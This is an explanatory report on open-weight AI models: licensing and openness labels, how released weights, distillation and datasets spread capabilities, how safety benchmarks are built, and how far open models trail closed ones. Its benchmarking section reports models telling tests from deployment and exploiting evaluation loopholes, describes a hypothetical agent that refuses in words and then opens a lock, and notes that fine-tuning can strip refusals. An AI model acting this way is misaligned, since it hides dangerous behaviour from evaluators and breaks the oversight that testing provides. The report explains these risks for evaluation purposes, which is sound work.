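# Open-source machine learning, the spread of AI capabilities, and safety benchmarking

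## What does it mean to release a model openly, and what does a safety benchmark measure?

Open-source machine learning means publishing the parts of a machine-learning system, such as the trained model, its code and its data, so that other people can use, study and change them. University researchers have worked this way for decades. Some of the most capable AI models are now public too, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. An ability that one well-funded laboratory develops can therefore reach other companies, universities, hobbyists and criminals, often within months. Safety benchmarking uses fixed sets of test tasks to measure how much harm a model could do, or how reliably it avoids doing harm.

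That testing matters more when a model is released for download. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can fix, restrict or withdraw it when something goes wrong. Downloadable models "come with no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), because people can copy and share the files indefinitely.

### The parts of a release

A language model is a mathematical function that turns input text into output text using billions of adjustable numbers, which researchers call weights or parameters. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Training takes a great deal of computing power, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who has those files, the code to run them and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

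Developers choose what else to publish. In a May 2026 statement on the vocabulary of AI openness, the G7 digital ministers listed five elements that determine how open a model is: the weights, the code that runs the model, the code that trained it, the training data, and any restrictions on use. Developers can also publish their method, usually as a technical report. In July 2026, for example, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, together with a detailed report and three pieces of its training infrastructure, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

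What outsiders can do with a model depends on which parts its developer releases. With the weights, they can run the model privately and train it further. A technical report helps a rival copy the technique. Outsiders also need the training code and data to rebuild the model or find out what it learned from. In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, Marcus argues that this separates open-weight models, which people can adapt, from true open-source ones, which they can also reconstruct and investigate more fully. Without the data, testers also cannot check whether it contained their test questions.

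The licence sets the legal terms. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), who helps to build such models, separates permissive licences from custom ones. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use, modify and sell a model as long as they keep the licence notice. Custom licences add conditions. The licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open, for instance, require a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model above a threshold of 20 million dollars, and several licences forbid particular uses. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of these terms. A licence does little to stop someone who is willing to break it. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

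### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and journalists often call any model that people can download "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, uses the term more narrowly. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, from 2024, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without their changes.

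Permission to modify a system is of little use without the materials, so the definition also requires the parameters, the complete source code for training and running the system, and what the Initiative calls "data information", which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. The developer must also list where others can get the public data and any data that third parties provide or sell. The same requirements apply to anyone who publishes only the weights and calls them "open source weights".

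Commercial releases do not provide enough information about their data to qualify as open-source AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information that the Initiative's AI definition requires. (The ten criteria that Mozilla prints beside this comparison come from the Initiative's older definition for software, which has no data requirement.) RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026) covered 40 downloadable models. Half had licences that the Initiative approves and half had restrictive ones, but none qualified as open-source AI. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, left out OLMo and Pythia, two research model families with public data, code and weights, because they were not competitive with the models in its sample.

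The G7 (2026) ministers responded to this muddle with four labels.

| Label | Weights and running code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All of it | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All of it, or a detailed description of whatever the developer cannot legally or technically share | Open source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open source |
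| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use |

Going by Lambert's account of the licences, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 would count as Open Weights AI, while Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open would be only Weights Available. In everyday usage, though, a model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, whatever the licence says and whether or not the training data is public.

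People still disagree about which models count as open source. Marcus counts Nvidia's Nemotron models as truly open source; Lambert says that Nvidia has released much of their data but not all of it. Both could be right, since the Open Source Initiative's definition lets a developer withhold data that it cannot share, provided that it describes the data fully. RedMonk reports that purists object to this, saying that nobody can independently replicate a model if any of its data is missing. Pragmatists answer that licensing such data is complicated and that the datasets are impractically large. The G7 text is closer to the purists' position. According to the Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped draft it, the ministers accept a description in place of the data only where publication is legally or technically impossible.

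### Changing a model, and protecting it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to improve a model's contract drafting. It can also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which this happened without users intending it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Meta distilled its larger Muse model into Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Distillation requires only the original model's outputs, not its weights, so people can also distil closed models, which are available only through a company's service.

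Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, which loses some precision but lets a model fit on cheaper hardware. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format, they would fill about 1.6 terabytes. Meta runs the model on two Apple desktop computers with about one terabyte of memory between them, which leaves room for roughly ten bits per parameter at most.

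A derivative is a model made from another by any of these routes, or by merging the weights of several models. Hugging Face hosts over two million models, many of them derivatives.

Developers protect models with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights. Meta, for example, gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was going to publish the weights, and Moonshot removed hacking data before it released a later model (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). System-level safeguards are outside the weights and include filters that block certain requests, staff who watch for misuse, and the power to close an account. The developer of a closed model can use both kinds. When somebody downloads a model, the system-level safeguards don't come with it, and the new operator decides whether to build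 others.

### Inside a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark consists of items, a harness, a scorer and a metric. The items are tasks, such as exam questions, requests for help with a crime, or jobs in a simulated office. The harness is the software that presents each item to the model and collects the response. The same model can do much better if the harness settings include a web browser, a longer time limit or clearer instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of bringing out a model's full ability.

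The scorer assigns a score to each response. For a multiple-choice question, it compares one letter with the answer key. For free text, evaluators usually rely on human graders or a second language model with written grading instructions, and both make mistakes. A crude scorer that searches for the words "I can't" will record a refusal even if the model writes them and then gives the dangerous answer.

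The metric combines the individual scores into a single number, most simply the percentage of items on which the model succeeded. Chance affects that number. If a model refuses 90% of 200 harmful requests, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a rival that refuses 88% may be no worse. The choice of metric can also greatly change how safe a model appears. Suppose a model gives in to a harmful request on 1% of attempts. A benchmark that tries each request once will report a refusal rate of about 99%. But if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a user who tries a hundred times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

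### Capability, refusal and behaviour

Safety benchmarks also differ in what they are meant to measure. Some test for dangerous capabilities, meaning knowledge or skills that would help a person cause serious harm. A well-known example is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Others, such as HarmBench, send the model harmful requests and record how often it complies. A newer group tests the actions of agents, which are models that use software tools.

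A made-up benchmark question shows how much these measurements differ. The lock on an office biscuit tin has a three-digit code made of three different odd digits, in rising order, that add up to nine. The question is what the code is, and the answer is 135. In this example, opening the tin counts as a serious harm.

Suppose a model is asked for the code to a locked tin and replies "135". On a capability test, this answer is correct and is evidence of danger. On a refusal test, the model fails because it helped. For the agent test, the evaluators make the model an office assistant, tell it to count the kitchen supplies and leave the tin shut, and give it a command that turns the lock. The scorer reads the log of commands, and the model passes if it mentioned the code but never used that command.

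| Response | Capability test | Refusal test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "135", lock untouched | Ability shown | Fail | Pass |
| "I can't help with that", lock untouched | No ability shown | Pass | Pass |
| "357", lock untouched | No ability shown | Fail | Pass |
| "I can't help with that", then the model opens the lock | No ability shown, if the scorer reads only the text | Pass, if the scorer reads only the text | Fail |

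In a capability test, a polite refusal does not show whether the model was unable to solve the puzzle or merely declined, so a careful evaluator tries to get past refusals before recording a low score. This is essential with open weights, since anyone can fine-tune the refusals away and keep the ability. Refusal benchmarks differ in how they score the wrong answer, "357". Some count any attempt to help as a failure. Others grade how useful the answer would be to a wrongdoer, so a useless answer does not worsen the score.

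All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way under examination as in use. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

### A short chronology of open releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI time to watch for trouble between steps.

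Meta took a different precaution in February 2023, when it offered the weights of LLaMA only to researchers who applied for them. Someone leaked the files within about a week. In July Meta published Llama 2 openly, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before answering, and Özcan and colleagues describe it as comparable to a closed model that OpenAI announced at about the same time. Meta's Llama 4 followed in April and disappointed many users. According to Fortune (2026), Meta later admitted that it had boosted some of the benchmark scores by using specialised versions it never released, so those scores were not for the model that people could download. In August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

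By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights eleven days later. Moonshot says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 (Fortune, 2026).

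Meta changed course twice during the year. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April. On August 10 it released the small Muse Glimmer, along with an essay in which its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also planned to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro later that month and put its weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

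## How do released models and datasets spread capabilities?

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model that very few organisations could afford to train, but hardly anyone could run it at home. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, while an expensive gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people therefore get a published model's abilities only after somebody else has hosted the model, shrunk it, retrained it or copied its training method. Each route does part of the work for the recipient, who must still supply the remaining computing power, data or skill.

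### Downloading and hosting

Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to repeat the research, failed experiments and training run that produced it, but still needs a machine that can hold it. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek published mostly at eight bits each, so the files come to roughly 671 gigabytes. That is more than the 640 gigabytes of memory on a standard AI server's eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors (GPUs).

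Many users pay a hosting company to run an open model instead of running it themselves. The company downloads the weights once and charges by the token, the word fragment that language models read and write. Customers need no more hardware or skill than they would for a closed model, and hosts compete on price because any company can host the same files. In *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gave list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, which GLM-5.2 had beaten in a test of web-page design.

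### Fine-tuning

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model skips pretraining, the first stage of training on trillions of tokens, and needs to supply only the examples for the final stage. Memory used to be the main obstacle to fine-tuning. Running a model at 16 bits takes two bytes per parameter, but ordinary training takes about sixteen, because it also stores the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes to run and 112 to train.

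In 2021 Microsoft researchers published a way round this, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves each large matrix of weights W fixed, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to the original:

W′ = W + BA

LoRA fine-tunes a model by keeping a weight matrix W fixed and training two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. In 2023, University of Washington researchers combined LoRA with four-bit storage of the model's weights and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte GPU.

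The fine-tuner still has to find or write good examples, and then check that the model has not lost other useful behavior, such as refusing dangerous requests.

Well-funded companies also build on other developers' released models. In November 2025 the American start-up Deep Cogito released Cogito v2.1, which it presented as the leading US open-weight model. It was a fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026). The practice then became common. Hugging Face's summer survey found that most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that the publisher had fine-tuned, quantised, converted to another file format or adapted to particular chips, according to a summary by the financial news site 华尔街见闻, *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

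### Quantisation for consumer hardware

Meta's Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, takes about 60 gigabytes at 16 bits. Quantised versions take less than 20, so they fit on one high-end gaming card. Users need almost no skill to run them, because a volunteer has usually converted the model to GGUF, a format for running models locally, and uploaded it. 华尔街见闻 reported that the number of Hugging Face repositories that declare the gguf library grew by 464% between January and July 2026, while the total number of model repositories grew by 21.5%.

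Few of the ten largest model families come with official GGUF versions. Volunteers make them instead, and people download GGUF builds of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, nearly 40 million times a month. In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) found that independent developers' share of all downloads had risen from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's models. So even if a laboratory publishes only a very large model, others can soon have it running on small machines. By July 2026 volunteers had made GGUF builds of Kimi K3, although running one still takes several machines.

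Some recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces computation by passing each token through only some of the parameters. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a slow computer can run it if it has enough memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that models small enough for a consumer GPU were matching the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

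Some models can run on a phone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal.

### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer needs the original model (the teacher), a smaller student model and enough computing power to fine-tune the student. The developer avoids much of the work of finding out how to produce the teacher's behaviour. Distillation also needs far less data than pretraining, which takes trillions of tokens. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens.

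Ho estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a laboratory needs several-fold, though the evidence is thin and varies by subject. On MATH, a set of competition problems, student models distilled from R1 matched models with orders of magnitude more pretraining. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the saving was only several-fold. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are another rough guide. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of stored knowledge. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

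An open teacher model has practical advantages over a closed one. The developer can generate as many outputs as the hardware allows and see all of the model's reasoning, under a licence that permits this use. A closed provider charges for every token, usually forbids customers from training competing models on the outputs, and can block anyone it catches doing so.

### Published methods

AI laboratories spend most of their computing budget on experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI, so a technical report that explains which idea worked can save a rival a lot of money. Sometimes much less information is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months and with little public information.

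A rival still has to train its own model. Ho points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, during which the leader would keep advancing. Reports also leave out details. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that can read everything their competitors publish, still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs.

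### Public datasets

People who use a released dataset don't have to collect and clean the data themselves, but they still have to do nearly all the computing needed to train a model. In December 2020 EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers, released the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including research papers, code and books. EleutherAI trained its own models on it, and Meta used its collection of books for the first LLaMA. Those books were pirated copies. After a Danish anti-piracy group complained in 2023, the site that hosted them took them down, but the models had already been trained on them.

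In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web with their captions. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, one of the first good image generators that anyone could download, on parts of it. In December 2023 Stanford researchers found links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in the dataset. LAION withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024, but this did not change the models that others had already trained on the original.

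A more recent case is FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens of web text that Hugging Face released in April 2024 along with the filtering code. The text comes from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Hugging Face also released an educational subset, which it built by using Meta's open-weight Llama 3 to grade about half a million pages and then training a filter on the grades. Anyone who downloads FineWeb still needs GPUs to train a model on it. Meta reported using 1.46 million GPU-hours to train a small model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, on about the same number of tokens. At two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about three million dollars.

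Specialised data is growing quickly. Users added 18,400 scientific datasets to Hugging Face between January 1 and November 20, 2026, compared with 4,200 in the same months of 2025, according to 凤凰网科技. Some communities have decided against full openness. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that leaves the recordings with the people who gave them.

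### One ability, from o1 to a laptop

Step-by-step reasoning is an example of how the routes combine. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions, on which its earlier GPT-4o had averaged 12%. It said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results rather than giving it text to imitate, and that more thinking time gave better answers. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the model's size, and it hid the raw reasoning from users.

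Two Chinese companies had reasoning models by the end of November 2024. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1, and Alibaba published the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released the finished R1 under the MIT licence, with a paper explaining how it made the model.

DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and a supply of problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts. A correct final answer earned a reward and a wrong one did not, with a small extra reward for using the right format. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

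advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. The method doesn't need people to write example reasoning for the model to copy, or a second large network to judge an attempt in progress. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

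Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then had the model generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only good ones. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and trained again. The paper also described two approaches that had failed, which may have saved other teams from trying them.

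DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and published those models too. The table gives scores for R1 and the four fine-tuned Qwen models. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model the same size as the largest of these four, using reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. Its scores are in the last row.

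| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen-32B, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

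The 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's mathematical ability while using a twentieth of the memory. It does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, which activates only 37 billion parameters at a time, so the saving is mainly in hardware. The smallest student fits on an ordinary laptop and still does well on MATH, but it fails most AIME problems. The last row suggests how much a teacher model helps. Of two models of the same size and family, the one trained on R1's examples scored more than 25 points higher on AIME and cost less to train.

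DeepSeek had not released its training data or training code, so others began rebuilding them. Hugging Face announced its Open-R1 project eight days after R1's release. By May, the project had published 350,000 reasoning examples generated by R1 and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on them, which scored 52.7% on AIME. DeepSeek's own model of that size, also trained on R1's outputs, scored 51.3% in the same test set-up, slightly below the score DeepSeek had reported for it.

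Copying the reinforcement learning proved harder, because DeepSeek's paper didn't give enough detail to reproduce its results. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and at first got only 30% on AIME, against DeepSeek's 47%. In March 2025, after several changes, the team reached 50% and published the code and 17,000 problems under the name DAPO. One change was to leave out problems that the model got right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt.

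Other groups focused on choosing better training examples. For a model called s1, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere picked only 1,000 questions, collected reasoning for them from Google's closed Gemini model, and fine-tuned Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model on the results in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. s1 reached 57% on AIME when the researchers made it continue reasoning after it would otherwise have stopped. The OpenThoughts project ran more than a thousand experiments to find out which examples work best. In June 2025 it released 1.2 million examples and a 7-billion-parameter model that beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 15 points on the 2025 AIME.

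Within nine months, a secret ability had become available through free models, datasets and working code. R1 is the most downloaded of the very large models that Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked in *The ATOM Report*, with 24.8 million downloads by May 2026. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it had 24.7 million.

### Counting models and downloads

Hugging Face had more than three million public models and over a million datasets by the end of November 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported, but few of the models are widely used. Hugging Face's summer survey found that 85.6% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads and that 1.5% of the repositories, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. In the spring, Hugging Face found that the top 200 models alone accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

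The two surveys disagree on the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads. The spring survey put it at about half, while the other put it at 85.6% in July. The share could not have risen that much even if every repository added in between had no downloads, so Hugging Face probably counted differently.

Among models of known size, those with under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Many of the small models do jobs other than chat. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can compare their meanings. Users and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in the first seven months of 2026. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out that year, and 13 date from 2022.

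Lambert and Brand leave such models out and track about 1,500 language models, which gives a more useful picture. In their data, total downloads reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are the most popular size, with a third of downloads, and all models under 10 billion together account for about three quarters. These models are small compared with frontier models, but they are big enough to hold a distilled version of R1.

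Counts of derivative models show which released models people build on. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen in March 2026. Constellation Research, quoting the summer survey, gives 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and by the end of November there were over 170,000. Some of these are new models with new abilities, but many are the same model converted to another file format, which only makes it easier to run. Lambert and Brand exclude format conversions and anything with five downloads or fewer. By their count, 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen.

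Download counts are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. If a software company's automatic tests fetch a small model every time a programmer changes the code, the total can rise by thousands without anyone using the model. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one download. The total also excludes downloads from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

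Download counts can miss heavy use of a model. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27.2% of the open-model tokens at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hosting companies. It had no comparable presence in the download figures. Lambert and Brand nonetheless find that downloads and other measures of use mostly move together, so downloads are a better guide to trends than to the use of any single model. Repository counts have a newer problem, because they include repositories created by AI agents, which made up about one in seven of the new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技.

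Scientific papers provide evidence of model use that does not depend on download counts. At the latest editions of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Researchers may not be typical users, because they need to look inside models and repeat each other's experiments, but their use of these models is clearly deliberate.

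Even if these totals were exact, they would not help much in assessing misuse, because a criminal needs only one copy and the totals don't show which copy that is.

### Is openness what drives the spread?

If open release drives the spread of AI capabilities, then without it they would have spread more slowly or to fewer people. This claim is much easier to defend for spread to the people who use and adapt models than for spread to the laboratories that build them.

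The evidence that released models spread capabilities to users is close to direct. Nobody could have made 170,000 Qwen derivatives without Qwen's weights, and the makers usually record the parent model in a tag. If Alibaba had kept Qwen closed, these developers would have needed another open model, such as Llama, to build on. Cheap closed services could have given many of them access to similar abilities, but not a model they could run privately, retrain at will or keep after the provider withdrew it.

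The history of reasoning models suggests that capabilities can spread among laboratories without published methods. OpenAI told its competitors almost nothing about how o1 worked, yet several of them had reasoning models within months. Moonshot published a report on its model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, so neither company can have learned the method from the other's release. Kimi k1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning, and it scored 77.5% on AIME. Epoch AI compares such cases to the four-minute mile, which other runners put in the effort to match once one had shown that it was possible. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* makes a similar argument about the whole industry, in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead, the others work out what it did and reproduce it, and the gap closes until the next jump.

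Those accounts explain how R1 came to exist much better than they explain how small teams with modest budgets had reasoning models within weeks of its release. Most of these teams used R1's paper, its outputs or models distilled from it. Hugging Face says the release also changed companies' strategies, and some evidence beyond the timing supports this. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and cited DeepSeek as a reason for opening up.

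Distillation from closed models is the strongest rival explanation because it requires no openness from the leader. The s1 researchers got their examples from Gemini. Fast Company Middle East reports Google's allegation that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to learn how it works. If each reply were 5,000 tokens long, the replies would total 500 million tokens, an eighth of what it took to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

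Ho considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how laboratories with less computing power keep up, but thinks it only narrows a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation also seems unlikely to account for R1. OpenAI alleged in January 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but o1's reasoning was hidden, and DeepSeek's published method achieved most of R1's score without any examples of reasoning. Lambert, whom Ho cites, argues more generally that strong reasoning usually requires large-scale learning by trial and error, which a laboratory has to set up itself.

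Reductions in the computation needed for training are harder to separate from openness. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and guesses, very roughly, that o1 took ten times as many. Some of that reduction came from DeepSeek's own ideas and some from years of published research, so it is partly a result of openness. The amount of computing power that companies can buy is a separate factor. Ho tentatively thinks open models have stayed a fairly steady distance behind the frontier because the difference in computing power has also been fairly steady. If that is right, the laboratories releasing open models would fall further behind if the difference grew, however much they published.

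There is less evidence that capabilities spread through staff movement. Researchers carry knowledge with them, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but they also move to the richest laboratories, which can offer them more. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody seems to have measured how much know-how moves with staff, so staff movement could matter more than one would expect from the salaries.

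Open models seem to be closer to closed ones in coding than in science, which may help explain how capabilities spread. On the software engineering test DeepSWE, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5 solved 70%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects gives a reason to expect open models to stay close in coding: GitHub has a huge amount of public code, and a program can often check whether an answer works. That would make public data and automatic checking as important as public weights. This explanation of the scores is plausible, but the science comparison probably exaggerates the gap because DeepSeek's Flash models are its smaller ones.

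Openness can therefore fairly be called a driver of the spread of capabilities from one published model to everyone else. It also contributes to their spread from a closed laboratory to the first open one, but the size of that contribution is unknown, and rediscovery, distillation and computing power may each matter more. The cleanest test would be for the main open developers to stop publishing while everything else stayed the same. Something like this could still happen, because the supply of open models depends on a few companies that change their minds. In April 2026, Ho saw signs that Alibaba, whose Qwen models many others build on, was moving towards closed releases.

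## How far behind the best closed models are open ones?

In 2026 the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models that had come out two to ten months earlier. The range is wide because evaluators tested different skills and did not all use the same start and end points to measure the lag.

### Calculating a lag

To calculate a lag, an evaluator takes an open model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracts the dates:

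lag = date of the comparison − date when a closed model first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index, on which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, 2026, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. On December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind.

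The lag grew by 29 days because that much time passed between November 4 and December 3, while Kimi's performance stayed the same. People waited 64 days for open weights at Kimi's level, and by December 3 the performance of the best open model was 93 days old. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, and then it drops. An estimate made on release day therefore measures a model's lag at its lowest. Kimi's lag averaged about 78 days from November 4 to December 3.

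Raschka puts the release-day lags of earlier models at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. R1's lag is counted from OpenAI's announcement of o1. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1, which puts it about three months behind the Chinese leader.

The release date can be ambiguous. Kimi K3 was announced eleven days before its weights appeared, so counting from the announcement would cut its lag from 95 days to 84.

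These lags measure how long ago closed models first reached the performance that open models have now matched. Using them to predict when open models will match the current leader, which on December 3 was Claude Fable 5.2 with a score of 368, assumes that open developers will catch up as quickly as before.

### Comparing the estimates

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. On Epoch AI's version of the index for hacking skills, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026).

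Two government bodies have made their own estimates of the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous capabilities, covers only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects. An independent analysis posted on an internet forum in 2026 covers 17 benchmarks.

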